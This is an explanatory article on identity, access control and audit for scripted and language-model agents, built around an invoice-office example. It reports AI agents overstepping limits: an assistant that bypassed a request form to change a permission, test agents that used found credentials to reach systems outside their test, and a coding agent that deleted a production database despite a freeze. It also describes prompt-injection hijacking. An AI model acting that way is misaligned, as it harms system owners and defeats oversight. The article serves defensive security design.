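# Access controls and audit for scripted and language-model software agents

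## Scripted agents, reasoning agents and the controls they meet

A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation without step-by-step direction. Access controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine what the agent may read, change or spend. Audit is the later examination of records to establish what it did. Organisations have applied both to automated scripts for decades. Many now also run agents in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses the next action. Scripted and language-model agents often work on the same data, sometimes with the same passwords. An organisation that runs both must decide which controls they can share and which defences only the language-model agents need.

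### Kinds of agent

A *scripted agent* is software that acts on its own by following instructions written in advance, so that the same inputs and state give the same action. Examples include nightly backups and robotic process automation, in which software clicks and types in office programs as a clerk would. Such software does not necessarily count as artificial intelligence. *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories*, which the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote for federal agencies, excludes from its definition of AI any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".

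In a *reasoning agent*, a language model chooses the next action while the task is running. This discretion separates reasoning agents from scripts. The model acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a function outside itself, such as sending an email or making a payment. The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agents in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions".

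A *fixed workflow* falls between a scripted agent and a reasoning agent. It is a written sequence of steps, some of which may call a language model, but the model does not choose the next step. Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* makes a similar distinction between workflows, which follow "predefined code paths", and agents, which direct their own process. In the guide's simplest workflow, each model call works on the output of the previous one, with programmed checks in between. In another, a model sorts incoming messages, such as refund requests and technical questions, and code sends each type to its own branch. This is a borderline case because the model's label determines which branch runs, although a person wrote every branch. The guide also classifies as a workflow a pattern in which a central model breaks a job into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand. On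 a strict reading, that is a reasoning agent.

A *mixed system* is a set of scripted agents, fixed workflows and reasoning agents that share data, credentials or tasks.

### The ordinary code inside a reasoning agent

Scripted and reasoning agents differ by degree, mainly because every reasoning agent contains a good deal of ordinary code. A language model only turns text into text. To pay a supplier, it needs a *harness*, the software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and keeps its records. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and the values to use, such as a payment of 400 euros to a particular supplier. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. *Harness, Scaffold,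 and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defines the harness as this loop.

Andrea Chiarelli works for Auth0, a company that sells identity software. He describes the harness, which he calls the Agent Core, as code that engineers can analyse and test. It is the only part of the agent that touches the outside world, so it can refuse anything the model proposes. This is accurate for agents built this way, but it assumes that the harness can distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. If the agent's only tool is "run any command on this computer", the harness receives a line of text whose effects could be almost anything, and its power to refuse gives much less protection. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* lists loosely scoped access to shells, files and message channels among the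 main risks of this layer. The report also argues for evaluating model and harness as a pair, because a modest model in a carefully built harness can be more dependable than a strong model in a carelessly built one. Two agents that use the same model may therefore need quite different permissions.

Harnesses also differ in how much of the agent's order of work they fix. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, compares two leading products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code imposes phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and restricts its sub-agents to listed tools. Codex at first left the order of work to the model and relied on a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Codex has since added a planning mode and written role descriptions for sub-agents,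 so the two designs are now more similar.

Most agents in business use have followed predefined workflows. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found such workflows in 16 of its 20 case studies. One agent always looked up insurance coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks, and the model had freedom only within each step. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. The sample is small and ageing quickly, but it suggests that companies usually don't let agents act freely across their systems. Many products sold as agents are near the scripted end of the range. A practical way to place one is to ask, at each step, whether a person could have listed every possible next action before the run.

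### An invoice office

A firm's invoice office might use all three kinds. In a fixed workflow, code sends each PDF invoice to a language model, which returns the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The code then writes those fields into the invoice database. A nightly script compares each invoice with the purchase order and pays those that match exactly. A reasoning agent deals with the invoices that do not match. It reads emails from suppliers, looks up orders and delivery notes, writes replies, and can settle a dispute by releasing a payment.

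The office is a mixed system because the three share a database and a route to the bank, so an error that starts in one can cause damage in another. If the workflow's model misreads an amount, the invoice won't match the purchase order and no payment goes out. But if it misreads a bank account number and the purchase order has none to compare it with, the script will send the money to the wrong account that night, even though its own code has no fault.

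### One payment through the controls

Suppose a supplier writes that the firm has underpaid by 400 euros. The reasoning agent checks the delivery note, finds the claim correct and requests a payment. The request must pass through a sequence of controls before it reaches the bank, most of them much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out principles for nearly all of these controls.

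*Identification* comes first. The agent needs its own name, distinct from the clerk's and the script's. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a "principal" and make it the unit of accountability. If an agent uses the clerk's login, the clerk is accountable for whatever the agent does.

*Authentication* is proof that the requester is the principal it claims to be. Where a person would type a password, software more often presents a secret key or an *access token*, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do and until when.

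*Authorization* checks whether a principal may take a given action on a given object. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access checked, and refused unless a rule allowed it. They reasoned that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut someone out, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed for years.

*Approval* requires another party, usually a person, to consent to an action. In the invoice office, payments above a set sum might need the finance manager's consent. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a bank deposit box with two keys. Once different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box.

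*Execution* is the action itself, within any limits that still apply, such as a sandbox or a *spending cap*. Software enforces a spending cap on a single transaction or over a period.

*Logging* records who did what, when and on whose authority. Saltzer and Schroeder had reservations about relying on records instead of prevention, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. The stricter term *audit log* therefore means a record protected from those whose actions it describes.

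The order matters because each control depends on the ones before it. An authorization check needs a reliable identity to look up, and without one a log can't show who or what acted. Scripts and reasoning agents can go through the same sequence, but what a person can usefully approve differs. The finance manager can read the nightly script and approve it once, and that approval covers every run until someone changes the code. No text contains the reasoning agent's future choices, so the manager can approve only its tools and limits in advance, and then individual actions as they come up.

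### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*Least privilege* is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and, when someone misuses a privilege, leaves investigators fewer programs to examine.

Least privilege is easy to apply to the nightly script. An engineer can read the code, see that the script reads orders and invoices and pays suppliers on file, and grant only that access. Access for the dispute agent is harder to define, because the agent may need a delivery note today and a three-year-old contract tomorrow. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper that covers ordinary software agents as well as AI agents, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish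 least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A firm can grant broad access and accept the risk, or grant narrow access and have the agent ask for more as it goes, which takes time and requires a person or system to answer each request.

Even a narrowly granted permission can be used on behalf of someone who lacks it, a problem programmers met long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which he had no right to change. The operating system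 allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. In Hardy's example, a compiler acted with authority from both its operators and its user, but had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using for each write. The code was correct until the operators gave the compiler an additional permission.

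If the operators had applied least privilege and limited the compiler to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have ruined the statistics by naming that file for the debugging output. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that points to a file and permits its use. The compiler would hold one ticket from the operators for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

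The Tymshare compiler had no language model, so scripted agents can be confused deputies too. A reasoning agent can be misdirected through more inputs. Users directed the compiler through one known input, a file name. The dispute agent holds the firm's authority to release payments, and it reads whatever suppliers write. An email about a change to the supplier's bank details may be a fact to record or an attempt at theft, and it may also carry *prompt injection*, text that makes the model follow someone else's instructions.

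### How the kinds fail

A script repeats an error exactly and quickly. If its matching rule compares amounts but ignores currencies, the script will pay a 10,000-yen invoice as 10,000 dollars, and will do the same with every other yen invoice in the queue before anyone arrives in the morning. But a reviewer could have found the fault by reading the code, a tester can reproduce it at will, and the fault does not return once it is fixed. Reading the code of Hardy's compiler would not have revealed its fault, because the fault lay in a permission that someone granted later. A review therefore has to cover permissions as well as the program.

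The fixed workflow fails less predictably, since its model may read one smudged invoice correctly and the next one wrongly. But the surrounding code confines the error to a database field and gives the model no way to take other actions, such as emailing the supplier.

Reasoning agents vary from run to run in what they do as well as in what they read. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from January 2026, recommends running every test several times. It gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, which will succeed three times out of three only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). One clean demonstration before deployment is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Early mistakes can also spread because later steps build on them.

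The guide describes a simulated airline task in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found an unscripted solution through a loophole in the booking policy. The solution failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the customer better, though the airline might disagree. Because a loophole breaks no written rule, checking each action against the policy would not have blocked it. Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they may still allow combinations of actions that their author would have forbidden if they had foreseen them.

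NIST sorts the risks specific to models into three groups: hostile data, which includes prompt injection and poisoned training material; backdoors planted in the model; and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. It lists these alongside flaws that any software can have, such as a faulty login check. A reasoning agent is exposed to both sets of risks, because its harness can contain every kind of bug that a script can. The office still has reason to use one, because the script cannot resolve an invoice that fails to match, and a person or a reasoning agent has to read the supplier's email.

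### Four views and four disputes

Practitioners disagree about how to control an office like this one. Some would apply the same identity and access rules to every agent; NIST writes in a post on agent identity that many of the difficulties "have plagued identity management systems for decades". Others, whose view is close to Chiarelli's, would rely on fixed rules that software enforces outside the model. A third group would rely on the model's trained judgement, with other models as reviewers. A fourth would keep scripts as the default and give reasoning agents only low-risk work. The choice among these approaches depends on four disputed questions: whether anyone can prevent prompt injection or only contain it, whether human approval stops harmful actions, what an audit log must record and whether it can be trusted, and which spending limits suit which agents.

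## View one: the same identity and access rules for every agent

Supporters of the first view argue that a firm should manage a reasoning agent with the same tools it uses for other automated services. When a request to pay a supplier 400 euros reaches the firm's payment service, the service must establish which program sent it, on whose authority, and within what limits. The service has no way to detect whether a script or a language model composed the request, and the checks are the same in both cases. Companies have long handled these checks for automated services with machine identities, short-lived tokens and narrow permissions.

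The case for common rules is stronger when a firm uses both scripts and language-model agents. Suppose the office manages its dispute agent closely but leaves the nightly script with a five-year-old banking key in a settings file. Anyone who can read that file can pay suppliers, and so can the dispute agent if its file access is too wide. Strict rules for one kind of agent give little protection if the other kind has the same authority under loose rules. A single register of identities also gives the firm one place to withdraw access. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, an account of an October 2026 meeting of US officials and suppliers, includes the advice that one consistent security policy should cover users, devices, running programs and AI agents.

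The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to software agents and AI agents together. The project would run at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. It would cover agents inside an enterprise, where the operator controls both the agent and the systems it accesses, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

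### Five bad habits

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the paper, name five habits that organisations are repeating with agents.

One problem is shared credentials. If an employee gives an agent their own password, nobody can tell from the records which of them acted. The post recommends giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

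Another risk is relying on fixed, long-lived API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access. It does not prove who is calling, so anyone who copies it can use it. People often leave these keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs.

The third habit is granting broad access, which matters more when the agent looks for its own route to a goal. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. If the assistant used a shared administrator account, such an attempt could succeed, and the log would show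 an ordinary change by an administrator.

The post also warns against running agents on an employee's computer under the employee's account, where the agent can do whatever the employee can, in the employee's name. Finally, the post warns against asking people for approval so often that they stop reading the requests.

Most of these habits predate language models. Administrators have long shared service passwords, written keys into code and run scripts under a colleague's account. The flood of approval requests also has a precedent in attackers who send sign-in prompts to a phone until its owner accepts one. But a script does not stop halfway through a job to ask for a new data source, so among software agents, it is mainly language-model agents that flood people with requests.

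### The theft of the Drift tokens

A theft in August 2025 shows how much damage stolen credentials can do without any reasoning by an agent. Drift, made by Salesloft, is a chat tool that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of those businesses had connected it to their Salesforce customer databases, which Drift accessed with OAuth tokens. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' databases. Google's threat intelligence group reported that the attackers then searched the copied records for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

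Drift used AI to hold conversations, but the attackers presented valid tokens and ran ordinary database queries, without needing to trick a model. The same method would have worked against a script that copied contacts from one system to another. Two of the five habits are relevant here, because the tokens were long-lived and worked for whoever held them, and they gave access to more data than a chat tool needed.

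A later incident suggests that reasoning adds a risk of its own, which the earlier theft alone could not rule out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials, passed access information to one another and reached systems outside their test. A script would have ignored any credentials that its code did not mention. Reasoning agents therefore make careless storage of credentials more dangerous, though the remedy for both kinds of agent is to leave no reusable credentials exposed.

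### How a program gets an identity

That remedy raises a practical problem, because a program needs a secret to prove who it is, and someone has to store that first secret somewhere. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for machine identities that avoids the stored secret, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

An operator first registers the nightly script with SPIRE, giving it a name and listing facts that identify it, such as the machine it runs on, its operating-system account and a fingerprint of its program file. A central SPIRE server verifies the machine, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider. When the script starts, it requests its identity from a SPIRE process on the same machine, without sending a password. The process looks up the calling program's details through the operating system, checks them against the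 register, and returns a signed certificate with the script's name. The certificate soon expires, often within an hour, and SPIRE replaces it automatically.

The dispute agent can go through the same steps, but its certificate proves less because it establishes only which harness is running and where. The language model often runs on another company's computers, and the model version or its instructions can change without changing the harness's program file. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose abilities change while its level of trust stays the same. A firm can reduce the problem by recording the model version and list of tools in the register and requiring a new entry whenever either changes, but this works only if the firm learns of the change.

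### Two tokens

A certificate identifies the script, but the script also needs permission to pay a supplier. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for granting that permission. The script presents its certificate to an authorization server, which looks up what the script may do and issues an access token for the payment service. The payment service verifies the token's signature, then checks that the token is meant for this service, has not expired, and permits the payment. No person takes part, because the script acts on its own behalf.

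The dispute agent sometimes acts for somebody else. In an interview with Help Net Security, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes agents that work for the business from agents that work for one person. An agent that does a job for the business runs under its own identity alone. An agent that does a task for one person keeps its own identity, and each request also carries that person's. Thakker puts an agent that sorts support tickets in the first group, since it works across all customers and belongs to no one employee. An agent that changes an engineer's servers usually falls in the second. The dispute agent works for the firm if it goes through the whole queue unprompted, but if a clerk, Anna Weber, hands it one supplier's complaint, it works for her.

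OAuth Token Exchange is the standard mechanism for acting on another's behalf. The dispute agent sends the authorization server two credentials, Weber's token and its own. The server checks that this agent may act for this clerk and issues a new token that names both. The standard also lets the server issue a token that names only Weber. This amounts to impersonation and recreates the shared-password problem, so a firm has to configure its server to refuse requests for such tokens.

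These are the main fields in each token, with illustrative values.

| Field | What it holds | Nightly script | Dispute agent acting for Weber |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The server that issued the token | The firm's authorization server | The firm's authorization server |
| `sub` | The party whose authority the token carries | `nightly-script` | `anna.weber` |
| `act` | The party using that authority | Absent | `dispute-agent` |
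| `client_id` | The program that requested the token | `nightly-script` | `dispute-agent` |
| `aud` | The service that should accept the token | Payment service | Payment service |
| `scope` | Permission in broad terms | `payments:create` | Absent |
| `authorization_details` | Permission in specific terms | Absent | Release 400 euros to supplier 2081 for invoice 7734 |
| `iat` and `exp` | Times of issue and expiry | 02:00 and 02:10 | 14:05 and 14:07 |
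| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the key the holder must prove it has | The script's key | The agent's key |
| `jti` | A unique number for the token | `n-50112` | `d-88437` |

The two tokens share a format, so the payment service can check both with the same code. View one is attractive in practice because the dispute agent's added complexity fits into a few extra fields.

In Thakker's scheme, an agent may do only what both it and the person it acts for are allowed to do. If Weber can release up to 1,000 euros and the agent up to 500, the agent can release up to 500 for Weber. Naming both of them in the token does not enforce this limit. The token exchange standard leaves that to the firm, so either the authorization server or the payment service must apply the limit. If the payment service checks only the `sub` field, it will let the agent release Weber's full 1,000 euros.

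### Stolen tokens and hijacked agents

An ordinary token is a *bearer* token, which works for anyone who holds it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a key held by the agent. The agent creates a linked pair of keys, one private and one public, and signs its token request with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's `cnf` field. With every later call, the agent signs a short statement that includes the address it is calling, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The payment service checks that the signature was made with the key whose fingerprint is in the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce that signature.

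DPoP would have made the Drift tokens useless to anyone who stole only the tokens. It would have helped less if the attackers could also copy or use the private keys, so the keys need their own protection, such as hardware that never releases them.

Some firms go further and keep credentials away from the agent. A proxy, a separate program between the agent and the service, adds the credential to each outgoing request. Thakker recommends combining this with short-lived credentials and describes three ways it can fail. A proxy that adds credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If every agent shares one credential behind the proxy, the logs don't show which one made a request. If the credential store runs on the same machine as the agent, the secret has only moved to another place on that machine.

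A proxy and DPoP both protect against credential theft by outsiders, which threatens the script and the dispute agent alike. Neither stops an agent hijacked by prompt injection, because that agent still holds its own key or can still use the proxy, and its requests carry valid signatures.

### Narrowing authority

How much a hijacked agent can do depends on its token's permissions. Traditional OAuth scopes are coarse. For example, `payments:create` covers every payment, regardless of amount or supplier. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let a program request more specific permissions, and the permissions granted appear in the `authorization_details` field.

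Biometric Update gives the example of a fictional employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The workflow takes Emily's identity from her signed-in session and finds the dashboard in a catalogue of items she may see. A policy check confirms that she may request viewing access. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and her confirmation creates a record of the agent, her account, the dashboard and a single permitted action. The request system compares the submission with the record and accepts it once. An identical retry after a lost connection returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. If the assistant could press the confirmation button itself, the record would not prove that Emily had approved the request, so for riskier requests the example requires something the agent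 cannot supply, such as a fingerprint.

The same method would limit the dispute agent to one payment of 400 euros to one supplier. Applying it to the nightly script would be tedious and add little, because the matching rule in reviewed code already determines each payment. On this point, the shared standard allows different settings for different agents.

When an agent delegates work, it should also limit the authority it passes on to what the task requires. Suppose the dispute agent asks a second agent to summarise a three-year-old contract. If the dispute agent shares its own token, the second agent can also release the payment. The dispute agent should instead obtain a new token that permits only reading that contract. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents so that the authorization can be narrowed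 at each step.

Longer chains of agents are a weak point in current practice. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* argues that OAuth handles one agent acting for another, but that identity and permission can fragment once the second agent calls a third. The token exchange standard allows a nested list of earlier actors, but only for information. Services are supposed to base access decisions on the current actor and the party it acts for, so the payment service doesn't use the whole chain when it decides, although an investigator can read it afterwards.

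The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, deals with part of this problem. Booth and colleagues note that its authorization rules follow the draft of OAuth 2.1, a tidied version of OAuth 2.0. Under the November 2025 version of MCP, in force when they wrote, a tool server that uses these rules must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not forward them to another service. This closes a weakness that Thakker also describes, in which a caller's token can be stolen from any server that forwards it. But authorization in MCP is optional, and tools that run on the user's own computer take their credentials from the local environment, so the long-lived keys and borrowed accounts that NIST warns about remain possible.

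All these mechanisms assume that the parties recognise the same authorization server or trust each other's, but companies often do not. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* recounts a dispute in which Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, partly because Muse did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon's terms require agents to send a line of text with each request, but any program could copy that line or leave it out. The article argues that no widely adopted protocol yet establishes an agent's identity across organisations. If a supplier's own agent starts writing to the invoice office, the office will have no standard way to verify whom the agent represents.

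### Roles and attributes

Authorization servers and the services behind them need rules for deciding what to allow. Under *role-based access control*, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and gives the role to a person or program. The nightly script might have the role "invoice payer", which lets it read orders and pay suppliers on file. The script's task stays the same until someone edits the code, so the role can too, and an auditor can review the role in minutes.

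The dispute agent fits this scheme badly because a role broad enough for every dispute would include every contract and every supplier, although each case needs only a few documents. Under *attribute-based access control*, the system checks facts about the requester, the object and the circumstances at each request. A rule might permit a payment only if the agent acts for the clerk assigned to the case, the case is open, the amount does not exceed the shortfall on record, and the supplier's bank details have not changed for 30 days. The permission ends automatically when the case closes.

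Attributes therefore suit an agent whose task changes. 1Password, which sells credential-management software, makes the related argument that operators can set a policy for an ordinary program once and leave it alone, but a fixed policy can go out of date as a reasoning agent works. One standard that Booth and colleagues list, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, objects and attributes as a graph and can change permissions in response to events.

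The method is only as reliable as the facts it uses. If the dispute agent can mark a case as open or enter the shortfall, it can create the conditions for its own permission, so those fields need to come from systems it cannot edit. Combining data creates another difficulty. The concept paper asks how to judge the sensitivity of material that an agent has gathered from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. Weber might be allowed to read each of 200 supplier contracts but not to receive a ranked list of every supplier's discounts.

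Many firms will use both methods, setting the outer limits of access by role and deciding each case within those limits by attributes. The second view extends this idea with rules that check every tool call before it leaves the harness.

### What permissions leave open

The main objection to view one is that permissions limit what an agent can reach, not what it does with that access. A reader commenting under NIST's post wrote: "Agent actions cannot be controlled by permissions." In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, argues more carefully that someone who manipulates an agent may get it to do something unintended without exceeding its permissions. The application will receive an authorized request from a valid identity. Desai adds that an employee may recognise that a permitted action falls outside their job, but nobody can assume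 that an AI agent will.

A supplier might falsely tell the invoice office that it was underpaid by 400 euros and attach a forged delivery note. The dispute agent accepts the claim and requests the payment. The agent's identity is genuine, Weber did assign the case, and the token covers exactly this amount and supplier, so every check succeeds and the firm loses 400 euros.

A defender can reply that identity controls were never meant to prevent this. A clerk with valid permissions can also believe a forged note, and firms manage that risk with limits, second signatures and audits. The reply is fair, but a firm that gives an agent hundreds of cases a day faces the same mistake far more often. The objection is much weaker for the nightly script, because a reviewer can read the script in advance to see what it will do with its access.

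NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Harold Booth and three co-authors, in October 2026. Biometric Update summarises the ten tenets in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The model can propose any action, but a separate, deterministic check should decide whether the action goes ahead. To stop a confused deputy, NIST prescribes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

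These rules work well against an agent that tries to exceed its permissions. Text in a supplier's email may lead the model to request a payment of 40,000 euros, but the authorization server will refuse a payment the agent isn't permitted to make. The rules work less well against the forged delivery note, where the harmful request is within the agent's permissions. Narrower tokens reduce this risk, since an agent that can make only one specified payment has little left to misuse. But someone has to decide that the specified payment is right, and the token's narrow scope gives no protection if the agent supplies the details and Weber confirms them without looking. The third view mainly addresses this kind of harm, which occurs within granted permissions.

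According to Biometric Update, NIST itself says that current standards and products do not fully meet all of the tenets. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE has put a summary of them on an online resource hub. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as still soliciting comments, which the centre accepts on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.) The centre plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised supporting guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. A firm that adopts view one today can use established standards for most of the parts, but it will have to work out for itself how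 to combine them for reasoning agents.

### A third class beside people and services

Some respondents accept the need for strong identity but doubt that agents fit the existing categories. Aegis Labs (2026), a small organisation, told NIST that identity systems built for people and service accounts do not extend cleanly to autonomous agents, and that agents need their own class and authorization model. A discussion group at Kantara also planned to extend its framework of identity risks to cover agents, but found that it needed a separate one. The group observed that people can create agents without any standard process for issuing credentials, that an agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and that anyone can copy it in large numbers.

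Most of those features also describe ordinary cloud software. Programs in large data centres start, multiply and stop within minutes, which is one reason companies adopted SPIFFE. A better argument for a third class is that agents combine traits of services and employees. An agent has no body, employment contract or legal responsibility, but it interprets instructions and chooses how to carry them out, as an employee does. Reviewers may assume that its behaviour is fixed if the firm classes it as a service, or that it can tell what falls outside its job if they treat it as a person.

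Other responses to NIST are closer to the middle. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) examined filings to a separate NIST request on agent security and found agreement that the agency's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Even under the tenets, an agent is distinct from both the people and the systems it works for, which supports part of the case for a third class.

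The disagreement matters less once a firm lists what the new class would change. A register entry for the dispute agent needs a responsible owner, the model version, the permitted tools, the people it may act for and an expiry date. The nightly script also needs an owner and a review date, but no model version and usually nobody to act for. A firm can add the extra fields to its existing register, and the authorization server can refuse a token to any reasoning agent whose entry lacks them.

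## View two: fixed rules enforced outside the model

Supporters of the second view would let a language model propose actions but leave every decision to ordinary software. When the dispute agent submits a request to release 400 euros, a *policy engine* allows or refuses it by applying written rules, without using a language model. View one mainly controls which services an agent may use and on whose behalf, and view two adds a rule for each tool call and for its values, such as the amount and the bank account.

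Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, argued for this approach when NIST asked for comments on agent security in 2026, and summarised its response in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. Developers can instruct a model to refuse certain requests, but an attacker whose text reaches the model can override the instruction. AWS therefore wants a "security box" around the agent, a set of fixed controls that every exchange with the outside world must pass through. AWS sells such a product, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, so it gains if firms agree. The university researchers Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) reach a similar position in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents. They treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before anything runs.

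The approach requires very little knowledge of the model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may make a harmful request because of an attack, a mistake or ordinary pursuit of its task, and the paper's guarantees do not depend on knowing which. A firm can list payments that must never happen, such as one to a bank account that is not on file, even though it cannot list everything the dispute agent might do. An engineer can test that rule on a thousand invented payments before the agent goes live, and the rule will produce the same results afterwards, whichever model the firm uses.

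### Rules in the prompt

Many firms put their rules in the prompt, the text that the harness sends to the model. The prompt can't enforce these rules, so the model might not follow them.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming tools. He reported that the agent deleted his live production database during a freeze, when he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. No attacker was involved. The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This is an ordinary access control, and it works regardless of why the model issues a command.

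A written rule can also disappear before the model reads it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the harness cuts or summarises long histories. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent told not to delete release files unless a certain check succeeds. As logs and comments pile up, the harness may drop the rule or shorten it to something like "clean up when appropriate".

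Santos-Grueiro replayed the histories of agent runs on benchmark tasks, inserting a rule and reducing the available space to see whether the rule would survive. In AutoGen, a framework for building agents, a length-limited memory always kept the rule when it was in the protected system text, but lost it from the ordinary task history once other text reached 75% of the memory's available space. OpenHands, another framework, dropped or weakened such rules, depending on how it shortened the history. The original runs had used at most 11% of the available space, so the experiment doesn't show how often rules vanish in practice. In a separate trial of 90 runs, no model proposed an unsafe action, even when the rule was missing or damaged.

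Millstone and colleagues tested the effect of prompt rules that do reach the model. They gave agents six rules on handling data in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which firms use to track work and IT requests. The rules cut the share of runs in which the final answer repeated a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules, and forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%.

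### The reference monitor

The alternative dates back to at least 1972, when James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks programs' attempts to use files and other resources. The monitor must check every attempt, no program may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

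All three requirements apply to the dispute agent's payments. If the agent can also reach the bank with a key from a settings file, some payments bypass the monitor. If the agent can edit the rules, or the supplier records they consult, it can change which payments the monitor allows. A language model cannot serve as the monitor because nobody can determine from its billions of parameters what it will do with every input. A few dozen written rules and the program that applies them are small enough to verify.

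A harness can contain such a program, but it also does many other things, so designers often put the monitor in a *gateway*, a separate program that all of an agent's tool calls must pass through.

### One tool call through a gateway

Suppose the dispute agent requests a payment of 400 euros to supplier 2081. In the design by Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda, the platform that runs the agent first attaches the agent's identity to the call. The platform doesn't take this identity from the model's output, so the agent can't get a finance manager's permissions by writing "I am the finance manager".

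A component called a connector then parses the call into fields that rules can refer to: an action, a supplier number, a bank account, an amount and a currency. The policy engine compares these fields with the rules and permits the call, denies it, or holds it until someone outside the agent decides. A denied call never reaches the payment service. The agent receives a failure message without the reason, so an attacker learns less from it.

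If the engine permits the call, the gateway adds the payment service's credential, which the agent never holds. The gateway can also narrow a request before sending it, for instance by capping the number of records a search may return.

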